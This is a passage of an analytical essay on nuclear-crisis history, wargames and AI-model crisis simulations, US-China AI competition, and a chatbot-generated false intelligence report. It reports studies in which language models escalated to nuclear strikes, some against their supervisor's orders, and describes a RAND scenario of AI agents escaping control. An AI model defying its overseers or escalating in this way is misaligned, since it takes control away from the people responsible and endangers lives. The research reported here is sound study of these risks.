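In October 1962, American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. Several of President Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb them, but the air force could promise to destroy only about 90 per cent of the missiles it knew about. Kennedy chose a naval blockade. He later put the chance of war at between one in three and one in two. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025) cites those odds as a warning about what a new race could bring.

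During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States had many more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, but this did not make Kennedy confident. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) argues that no American president who faced a real prospect of nuclear war has believed that dominance was achievable or safe. Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the Soviet missiles from Cuba. In return, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade the island and secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey.

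Both leaders showed restraint, but they were also lucky. Washington did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba had about 100 tactical nuclear warheads, which they might have used against an invasion. On 27 October the American navy dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it and a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. The same day, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's permission. Kennedy had planned to retaliate for such an attack but decided to wait.

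On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Relations were already tense, as the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm because he did not trust the new system and reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile launches.

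Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors could have waited for ground radar to confirm the warning, so nobody knows how close the incident came to war. He doubted the alarm mainly because it showed only five missiles, and he would not have had that reason if the fault had shown 500.

### The Baruch Plan and later agreements

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for international control of atomic energy. A new authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of the work, from uranium mining onwards, and inspect countries for secret projects. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once these controls were working.

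The Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, in which countries would ban and destroy nuclear weapons before agreeing on controls, and it insisted on keeping its veto. Baruch's plan would have required Moscow to open its territory and stop its own programme while the Americans still had bombs, and the Soviet plan would have required Washington to disarm before it could check what Moscow was doing. Neither proposal solved the commitment problem that both sides faced.

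Distrust made a compromise even less likely. According to the historians Craig and Radchenko, Stalin was sure that the Americans meant to use the bomb against the Soviet Union and would let nothing stop him from building his own. Truman was willing to consider cooperation at first, but found that it would ruin him politically, especially after the public learned about Soviet atomic spies. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission voted on the Baruch Plan in December 1946, and the plan went no further.

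Later agreements required much less. During the Cuban missile crisis, one of Khrushchev's most important messages took about 12 hours to reach Kennedy in readable form. The two governments set up a direct teletype link, the hotline, in 1963. In the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, President Johnson used it to explain why American aircraft were heading towards a damaged American ship, so that Moscow would not mistake them for an attack. The hotline let the two governments clear up misunderstandings quickly, but it did not bind either of them to anything.

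Kennedy told his advisers that the main purpose of the limited test ban of 1963 was to halt or delay China's bomb. China refused to sign and tested its first weapon 14 months later. The agreement between the two leading nuclear states did not restrain a third that was determined to catch up.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 addressed the fear of losing a second-strike capability. It allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two sites each, with 100 interceptors per site, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site each. Both countries thus agreed to leave most of their cities open to retaliation.

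Satellites could check compliance with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because missile defences needed enormous radars that took years to build. In 1983 American satellites found a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk that violated the treaty, and Moscow admitted the violation six years later. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. Both sides went on adding warheads after signing it, but it shows that rivals can agree to give up a possible advantage if each can see whether the other has done the same.

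### How far the comparison goes

Nuclear history offers few cases, and those who study it live in a world where the rivalry did not end in nuclear war. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent in every year since the Soviet test of 1949, there would still have been a 46 per cent chance of reaching 2026 without one. Even at 3.8 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding war would have been 5 per cent. The absence of nuclear war since 1949 is therefore evidence against a very high annual risk, but it cannot show that deterrence was safe.

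Survivorship bias also affects the study of nuclear crises. Historians can interview the officers who decided not to fire, but if one of them had fired and started a full nuclear war, there might have been no historians left to study it. Gavin (2019), in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, warns that good historians pay attention to context and to what does not generalise, which disappoints governments looking for direct lessons.

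AI is harder to count than missiles because it is software, and companies build the most advanced systems for ordinary customers. Perry World House sees an advantage in this commercial development, because some industry standards and testing practices are already public and governments could refer to them in an agreement. But a treaty would also have to cover companies that compete with each other and update their products every few months.

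AI Frontiers expects intelligence agencies to be able to spot a superintelligence project, but they would not know from this how close it was to success. In 1964 American analysts had photographs of the plant enriching uranium for China's bomb but thought the plant was behind schedule. A data centre would be harder to judge from above, because the same chips can serve customers one week and train a new model the next.

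## Simulated crises with people and with AI models

A wargame is a simulated conflict in which players act as governments or commanders and face the consequences of their decisions. In a tabletop exercise, which is usually simpler, people talk through a crisis that a facilitator describes. Researchers use both to study events that have never happened, such as a nuclear war between great powers or a race to superintelligence.

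### What a wargame can show

Wargames are good at exposing misunderstandings. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a simulation from the 2010s in which American and Chinese teams played out a dispute at sea between China and the Philippines. The American team moved an aircraft carrier away from the area to reassure Beijing. This alarmed the Chinese team, who thought the carrier was now well placed to attack and harder to hit.

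Games can also change how officials think. In 1983 the American wargame Proud Prophet ended in a simulated nuclear exchange that left the world in ruins. According to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025), the game shocked its participants and helped turn US policy away from the idea that governments could control nuclear escalation.

Wargames cannot show how likely a war is. Designers want to study hard choices, so they usually start play after the crisis has begun. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) adds that games give players a strong bias towards action that real leaders do not share. Most games are also run only a few times. If half of all runs of a game would end in war, four runs would still have a 6 per cent chance of producing no war. A thousand runs would remove most of that uncertainty, but they would still only measure how often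 war breaks out in the game.

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) see much of a wargame's value in how and why players reach their decisions. Organisers therefore question players afterwards about what they were thinking.

### When nobody knows who attacked

RAND ran its Robot Insurgency exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Each session lasted two hours and had 11 to 14 participants, who played the president's senior national security advisers. Of the 50 people who took part, 17 were current or former US government officials and the rest were analysts.

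In the first turn, a huge cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and are taking control of factories, and nobody knows their goals.

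Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, found that the players' advice depended on whom they blamed:

- If China had done it, players considered it an act of war and wanted to move quickly to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China.
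- If an AI had escaped control, they wanted China's help immediately to lock down networks and stop it spreading.

The United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking Beijing for close cooperation. A loss of control could therefore lead to war between great powers if one government mistook it for an attack by the other. Players were also more inclined to respond aggressively when they did not know whether more attacks were coming.

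Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, so leaders could take them before deciding whom to blame. Players suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots. They also wanted the government to be able to trace an AI attack quickly.

Nobody played China in this exercise, so it cannot show whether China would have helped or how it would have reacted to an American mobilisation. The second turn also followed the same script whatever the players had recommended in the first, so no group had to face the consequences of accusing the wrong country.

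### Playing out a race to advanced AI

Intelligence Rising, a game that academics have been developing since 2019, covers the years before such a crisis. Some players lead governments, including those of the United States and China, while others run AI companies. Gruetzemacher, Avin and their colleagues (2025) analysed the game using the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years.

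Companies in the game generally ended up racing each other. They stressed safety to governments but often gave it lower priority internally. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports that governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". In the games that ended well, players with strong reasons to compete almost always cooperated.

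The attacks are what Katzke and Futerman would predict, and they show that people in the position of a declining state sometimes think of war as a solution. But they don't establish how often this happens, and the people who analysed the game also developed it. Because the game is about transformative AI, its players are likely to take the idea seriously from the start, whereas real officials might not.

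The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, tested more formally whether not knowing about a rival's AI makes people escalate. In two exercises in 2023, described in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security acted for Green State, whose ally was in a territorial dispute with Purple State, a nuclear-armed rival. The organisers randomly divided the players into two groups, only one of which knew how far Purple had built AI into its armed forces and intelligence services.

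Each player chose three responses to the first crisis from a list of 24. The organisers had scripted Purple to become more aggressive every round, whatever the players did. In the second round, Purple launched missiles at Green's ally, and in the third it hit Green's own early-warning radars and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

The two groups' responses to the first crisis showed no statistically significant difference. More than 60 per cent of players in each group combined different kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy, economic measures and military moves, and nobody relied on force alone. The group that knew less about Purple's AI made more diplomatic approaches to reduce its uncertainty. Players in both groups saw direct communication with the other side's leaders as a way to prevent mistakes. CSIS concludes that ignorance about a rival's algorithms makes escalation more likely only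 after conventional fighting has begun.

This is mild evidence against Sarah Kreps's fear that governments that cannot see a rival's progress will assume the worst. But the exercise had only 29 players, so it could have missed a small or moderate effect. The players were also uncertain about ordinary military AI, which is much less frightening than a rival who might be months from superintelligence.

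### Nuclear weapons in a war over Taiwan

*Confronting Armageddon*, a study republished by The Republic of Agora (2024), used 15 runs of a game about a war over Taiwan in 2028. The players, many of them senior, were experts on the region, military operations or nuclear strategy. They acted as operational commanders and could recommend using nuclear weapons or negotiating a settlement. Between runs, the designers changed China's nuclear forces and the rules on American attacks on mainland China.

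The pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when China's invasion was failing and the Chinese team feared that defeat would threaten Communist Party rule. American diplomacy did more than nuclear threats to stop China from risking a nuclear strike. Total victory was not possible, and players who wanted a tolerable outcome had to offer China a way to end the war without humiliation.

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, held a smaller exercise, Azure Dragon, with 15 players. Keay and Peters (2026) write in *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan* that the exercise was meant to find gaps in American military capabilities, and that it found heavy conventional fighting over Taiwan could turn into a limited nuclear war. Keay and Peters then ran AI simulations of the conflict. In *From Catastrophic Stability to Optimal Instability* (2026), they conclude that a limited nuclear war could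 settle into a fragile balance, with both sides tempted to escalate but afraid of an unlimited war.

RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* similarly describes AI simulations in which nuclear strikes usually stayed limited and stalemates were more common than victories. Like Keay and Peters, it calls this result "optimal instability", so it may not be independent support for their findings.

Katzke and Futerman describe the gamble of attacking in the hope that the war stays limited. These games suggest that the gamble could succeed at first, but they give much less reason to think it would keep succeeding, especially if one side believed that losing the war also meant losing the race.

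### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have also put language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in charge of imaginary countries. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the training that makes a chatbot follow instructions and avoid harm.

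Eight countries interacted for 14 turns, each representing a day. In any one simulation, the same model controlled all eight. The model could choose from 27 actions, including trade talks, cyberattacks and, for countries that had the weapons, nuclear strikes. Another model described the consequences after each turn. Some simulations began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others began peacefully.

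All five models escalated to some extent, and most did so even when the simulation began peacefully. They tended to build up weapons in response to each other, and they sometimes became violent with little warning. Peaceful actions were still more common than aggressive ones, and nuclear strikes were rare. Some of the models' explanations for aggressive choices involved deterrence or the advantage of striking first.

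A follow-up in 2025 tested 12 newer models. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), the results were similar, and models with better reasoning were not safer. Some models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. This is more serious than bad advice because a government could not fix it by giving better orders.

### Frontier models in a nuclear crisis

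In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set newer models against each other in longer crises. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against itself.

On every turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted what the other would do. Each then announced what it intended to do and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw them described in words, without numbers to show which were more extreme.

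Payne also introduced accidents. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model knew it was a mistake. At least one accident happened in 86 per cent of games.

The table counts a model's game against itself twice, once for each side, so each model has 14 results.

| Model | Reached tactical nuclear use or higher | Reached the threat of a strategic strike or higher | Reached all-out nuclear war |
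|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for use against military targets in the area of fighting, while strategic strikes hit the enemy's homeland. Panda and Reddie note that tactical use occurred in 95 per cent of games. This may overstate how often weapons exploded, because Payne's scale ranks the threat of a strategic strike above tactical use, so a model that made the threat without firing a weapon could be counted as having reached tactical use.

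All-out war was much rarer, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because an accident made an already extreme choice worse. In one case it had chosen a wide nuclear campaign against military targets, which it described as "strictly limited". Real leaders could also order a strike they think is limited and end up with something larger.

Deadlines seemed to make a great difference to GPT-5.2. In games without one, it reached tactical nuclear use once in six appearances and lost every game against another model. In games with a deadline, it reached that level in all eight appearances and won six. Two games ended with a nuclear strike on the last turn. In one of them, GPT-5.2 had shown restraint for 18 turns, and Gemini had just predicted that GPT-5.2 would use only conventional forces.

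The effect of deadlines is one of Payne's most relevant results, because a state that is losing a race to superintelligence may also feel that it has a deadline. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, such as one in which a regime was fighting for survival, so GPT-5.2 may have been reacting partly to the stakes. Separating the two effects would require running the same scenario with and without a deadline.

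Eight of the 30 available actions involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of choices. The opponent de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes.

GPT-5.2 was predictably restrained in games without a deadline, and it did badly too. It usually announced modest actions and then carried them out, so its opponents learned that they could safely push further. Payne also suggests that two leaders who believe each other's threats may escalate faster, citing the game in which Claude played itself and reached nuclear use on the fourth turn. This is weak evidence, since each model played itself only once and Gemini, whose threats were less believable, reached nuclear use on the first turn.

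### How much the wording matters

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found far less nuclear use when they asked models single questions. They started with 151 scenarios written by international relations experts and made 9,514 versions by changing the country that the model advised and adding sentences to the text. They put every version to each of eight American and Chinese models five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

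In half of the scenarios, the model had to decide how far a nuclear-armed state should escalate a crisis. It could do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons. Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models threatened to use them much more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model.

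Part of the difference from Payne's results comes from the length of the games. Payne's lasted almost 16 turns on average, and a model with a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in more than a quarter of games that long. That is still much less than the 64 per cent for GPT-5.2, which was in both experiments. The rest of the difference may arise because Payne's crises build up as each side reacts to the other's last move.

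Changing only the country in the scenario had a large effect on the models' choices. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or strike 31 per cent of the time for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and about 10 per cent for the United States. These differences do not necessarily reflect prejudice, because countries have different nuclear policies. In a sample of answers for China, a quarter mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

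Sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible had a smaller effect. They raised the share of nuclear choices by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about four points for GPT and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. Jensen and colleagues also cite an experiment in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

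Asking the same question again could change the answer too. In the crisis scenarios, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of prompts. For 24 per cent, its five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. An adviser who asked only once would not know that the model might recommend something very different if asked again.

League and Dawson think the goals in a game may matter more than which AI model plays it. They set up a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, and let AI players choose their own goals. The players avoided war, although they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. They avoided it again after Red received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

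They ran each version only a few times, and they also let players describe any action, whereas Payne's players had to choose from a list. They therefore cannot tell which difference from Payne's design mattered. But Payne's records contain a hint that wording played a part. In one game, Claude justified an aggressive move by citing the scenario's statement that the opportunity might not come again.

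Panda and Reddie suspect that the texts used to train models help explain how the models behave in these simulations. Nuclear strategists have written a great deal about threats and resolve but much less about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing they would. A model trained on these texts would learn little about the doubts that officials express in private.

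Both explanations could be right, since a model may have learned many aggressive strategies but use them mainly when instructed to win. If so, better instructions should help. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) supports this by showing that two simple, non-technical changes to the design of an earlier wargame substantially reduced escalation. A careful government could use such changes to reduce the risk, but a careless or ambitious one could make the same model more dangerous with a few sentences of instructions.

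### How models compare with experts

High rates of nuclear use by AI would be less surprising if people made the same choices in the same game. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues gave their scenarios to human players, so their results cannot show whether people would.

Max Lamparth, who also worked on the experiment by Rivera and colleagues, led a study that did compare people with AI models. More than 100 national security experts and several simulated teams of AI players faced a confrontation near the Taiwan Strait between an American carrier group and many small Chinese militia vessels. Nuclear weapons were not an option. People and models made broadly similar choices, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected their answers.

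On this evidence, language models can broadly imitate expert opinion, but nobody should rely on them to predict what experts would do at the most dangerous moment of a crisis. Two advisers could agree on most questions and still differ on whether to open fire, and that one difference might start a war.

In a game at George Mason University, a human team playing China faced two versions of the US National Security Council, one made up of people and the other run by AI. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024) reports that the AI council tried to minimise confrontation, while the human council seemed more willing to fight. The Chinese team backed down against the human council but attacked the islands of Kinmen and Matsu when it faced the AI.

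The AI's caution may therefore have invited an attack, much as GPT-5.2's restraint did in Payne's games. But this was a single comparison, and everyone on the Chinese team was American. Americans can badly misjudge what will reassure or alarm Beijing, as Swaine's carrier example shows.

### An AI agent in Beijing's place

On 21 July 2026, members of two committees of the US House of Representatives, from both parties, played the American government in an exercise against an AI agent that acted for China. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes the exercise, which CSIS named after the agent. The agent had been trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

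The game's scenario began in summer 2027, with Chinese forces cutting Taiwan off during a huge military exercise. Beijing wanted to slow the movement of American troops and supplies by attacking transport networks. Each side had a limited number of tokens to divide among ten areas. Five were traditional targets, such as ports and railways, and five involved newer weaknesses, such as AI software for planning deliveries. A side won an area by placing at least three more tokens there than its opponent.

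The game had three moves:

1. The Americans spread their defences widely. Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for about three to five days.
2. The Americans protected the main transport hubs but left important commercial services exposed. Red Kraken attacked the ports again, along with logistics software and the IT companies that connect shippers with the military.
3. The Americans again defended many areas. Red Kraken attacked undefended AI logistics software and corrupted the data that people used to plan shipments.

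CSIS sees this as a sign of how China might delay an American response without making its intentions clear. That would be dangerous in a crisis, because American officials would have to decide whether they were seeing a warning, preparations for a war or the start of one.

The game gives less evidence about how clever the AI was. Suppose each side had 20 tokens and the Americans put two in every area. An attacker who could see this would need only five tokens to win an area, so it could win four areas. A very simple program could have found the same gaps. The result also comes from a single game. Nobody knows how closely an agent trained on past Chinese operations would match Chinese leaders' choices in a new crisis.

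Red Kraken did not choose whether China should go to war or use nuclear weapons, so the game cannot be compared directly with Payne's. It is better evidence about weak points in American transport networks than about whether Beijing would start a war.

### Players with nothing to lose

Human players know that nobody will die, which could make them more reckless than a president, though worrying about how they look to colleagues could make them more cautious. They also play for only a few hours, without the exhaustion and political pressure of a real crisis. A game can show that experienced officials would consider a nuclear strike, but not that they would order one.

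Simulated crises are harder to interpret with language models than with people. Rivera and colleagues told the models that their actions would have real consequences and did not mention a simulation. But a model that recognises the test and treats it as fiction may escalate because nuclear crises in stories usually do. Payne also gave the leaders in his game personalities and described one as unpredictable, so some of the wild behaviour may have come from models playing their assigned roles.

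Models can also repeat history instead of responding to the current situation. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic wargames in which the AI playing France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model like that might do well in a test based on the Cuban missile crisis but still give poor advice in a crisis over superintelligence, which has no historical precedent.

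Panda and Reddie conclude that games between AI models provide evidence about the models but very little about how people would behave in a nuclear war. Exercises with human players, despite their small numbers, are therefore better evidence about a war that human leaders start. Experiments with models matter more if leaders rely on AI for advice. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but a model could still influence which options those humans see.

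League and Dawson propose running one scenario a few hundred times with one model, varying only the goals and whether players choose from a list. This would help show whether escalation comes from the model or the game. A government would still need to test the exact system it planned to use, including its instructions and documents, which Jensen and colleagues warn could change how the model behaves.

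## What the United States and China are doing now

The race that theorists fear requires at least two governments hurrying to get superintelligence first. American officials often talk about winning an AI race with China, but it is unclear whether they mean a race to superintelligence or whether China has joined one.

### Whether there is a race

The U.S. government's statements about its own aims are the best evidence for a race. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission wanted a Manhattan Project-like programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan titled *Winning the Race*. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump from September 2026: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

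That same month, the Associated Press reported that Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". He softened this in early November, when Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Two weeks later, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". Throughout, he has wanted the United States to stay ahead of China.

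The AI race between the United States and China is often about something other than superintelligence. The goal of the AI Action Plan is for the United States to have the largest AI ecosystem, so that it can set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, want the country to move "as quickly as possible" and complain that the plan mentions China only twice. The introduction to the collection by Kreps and colleagues cites an article that lists five separate AI races between the two countries. A government could try hard to win several of them without trying to build a superintelligence.

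Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, found few signs that China was racing to AGI to dominate the world. His paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* concludes that the story of such a race comes largely from the United States. American companies have reasons to repeat it, since a company that persuades Washington it is in a race can ask for lighter regulation and faster building permits. In August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

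In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo puts more of the blame on Washington officials and think tanks, and singles out Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser. He also traces one of their main ideas, that computing power was a chokepoint governments could control, to people who worry about AI safety. Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend, popularised the idea. Miles Brundage, who now warns against unbridled competition, helped write an influential 2018 report that drew attention to it.

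China's published plans are mostly about putting AI to use. Its "AI Plus" programme of August 2025 set a target of more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and 90 per cent by 2030. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Dodge and Hochberg see this proposal as a trick. They think China is behind and so wants rules that American courts will enforce and Chinese officials can ignore. The proposal alone is not enough to tell whether they are right, because a government would propose much the same thing whether it wanted everyone to slow down or only its rival.

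In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay on the difficulties of governing AI. It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay is good evidence that people close to the leadership take loss of control seriously, but weaker evidence that China will show restraint. A government that fears an intelligence explosion must believe one is possible, and that belief could also persuade it to race, or to attack a rival that was ahead.

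US policy on chip exports is hard to reconcile with a race for world domination. In May 2025 the Commerce Department cancelled a Biden-era rule limiting exports of AI chips around the world, two days before it was due to take effect. That December, Trump said that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chip to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. Supporters argue that such sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. That makes sense in a contest for market share, but a president who expected computing power to decide who ruled the world would be unlikely to sell it to China.

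On this evidence, the two countries are competing hard over AI, and many Americans describe the competition as a race. But neither government has yet acted as though it expected superintelligence to decide the outcome within a few years.

### The gap in computing power

In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI compared one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, with the largest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger had about 7 per cent as much computing capacity, so with both sites running at full capacity, it would need about 14 months to train a model that Colossus 2 could train in one. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy than Nvidia's to do the same work.

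The comparison covers one site in each country, so it is only a rough guide to the national gap. A Chinese company can also divide its work among several sites or use chips that are not in China. Dodge and Hochberg cite a Reuters review of more than 50 Chinese tender documents, which found at least 11 organisations seeking access to restricted American chips through cloud services. (An AI model drafted much of that part of their article.) Despite the gap in computing power, the best Chinese models are only months behind the strongest publicly available American ones.

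Stealing a finished model would save China the cost of training it. Brundage expects American companies to remain vulnerable to such theft for some time, and thinks other states would then be limited mainly by the computing power they had to adapt and run stolen models. If superintelligence is valuable because a state can run huge numbers of copies, a thief with a fourteenth of the chips would still be far behind.

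A gap this large could persuade China to give up, as in the model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, or give it a stronger motive to stop the leader by other means.

### Why Taiwan matters

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but a Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures them. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims the island as its territory. A blockade or invasion could therefore cut off most of the chips that American AI companies depend on.

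A war that stopped production in Taiwan might shrink the American lead over China in computing power. Suppose the United States has ten units of computing power and adds five a year, all made in Taiwan, while China has one unit and adds half a unit a year from its own factories. After two years, the United States would have 20 units and China two, a ratio of ten to one. If war stopped Taiwan's production at the start, the United States would still have ten units after two years and China would have two, a ratio of five to one.

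With these invented numbers, a war over Taiwan would slow the leader but not put China ahead. China would also be unlikely to capture a working chip industry, because the factories need foreign machines, materials and software, and their engineers might flee or refuse to work. An invasion therefore looks like a poor way to win an AI race, but it looks better to a government that mainly wants to delay its rival and has other reasons to want the island.

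Rendall and colleagues treat AI as making an old dispute worse. Beijing claimed Taiwan long before anyone made AI chips there. But if American leaders believe their lead in AI depends on the island, they have more reason to fight for it. If Chinese leaders know this, they have more reason to see American support for Taiwan as part of an effort to keep China behind. The United States is building chip factories at home, which should reduce its dependence over time, but until then a crisis over AI could turn into a war over Taiwan.

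### The false report about a Chinese ship

AI has already contributed to one dangerous moment between the two countries. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September, describes the incident, citing four anonymous sources.

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, and the chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. The familiar format apparently made the mistake look like ordinary intelligence work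 (Schuler 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*).

The military prepared to intercept the ship. Two of the sources said that armed personnel were getting ready to board it, and two said that aircraft were already in the air. According to CNN's account, as excerpted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), officials looked more closely at the intelligence only just before the operation was due to begin. They found that the intelligence report relied on a chatbot, which was wrong, and the military called off the operation. One source called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

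People caught the error by checking the evidence behind the report, but very late, after the false claim had passed through the system and set forces in motion. Schuler adds that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different AI systems and safety procedures, and have no single standard for checking AI output. The next error could therefore reach officials who have less time to check it or don't know that AI was involved.

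CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) points out that CNN also could not find out whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. That makes it hard to say what went wrong. The chatbot may have invented the cargo, misread an ambiguous manifest or responded to an analyst's leading question, and each problem would need a different remedy.

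Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that the mistake happened under direct human supervision, and criticises politicians and AI companies for worrying about rogue AI instead. The incident shows that a fairly ordinary chatbot can create a crisis if people trust it too much. But it provides little evidence about whether a far more capable system might escape control, so it is no reason to dismiss that danger.

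The incident also does not show that AI makes military mistakes more common. Nobody has published how many AI-assisted reports were right, or how often analysts make errors without AI. In 1993, without using a chatbot, American intelligence wrongly concluded that the Chinese ship *Yinhe* was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After a standoff of several weeks, inspectors in Saudi Arabia found none. In the 2026 war with Iran, an American missile strike on a school killed an estimated 120 children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that investigators identified the main failures as a missed note from an analyst and computer systems that did not share information.

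The *Yinhe* affair also gives some reason to doubt that the boarding would have started a war. China was furious in 1993 but did not fight. But it is much stronger now, and an armed boarding during another war could have killed Chinese sailors. No outsider can say how Beijing would have responded.

Chinese state media used the story to call for cooperation. Shen Yi, a professor at Fudan University, told the *Global Times* that AI's speed becomes a risk when it takes priority over checking.

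American commanders recognize that false information is a problem, but they tend to attribute it to enemies. Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026) reports that Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of Special Operations Command, warned in August that hostile actors with simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information. He also said that AI had let his forces carry out missions that were once impossible. The false report about the ship had come from an analyst in his own command a few months earlier.

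In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to make the military an "AI-first" force, which includes using AI to turn raw intelligence into military action faster. CNN reports that officials fear falling behind China if the two countries ever fight. The two countries are clearly racing to use AI militarily, and this race can cause a crisis even if no one builds a superintelligence.

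### Whether competition is making AI less safe

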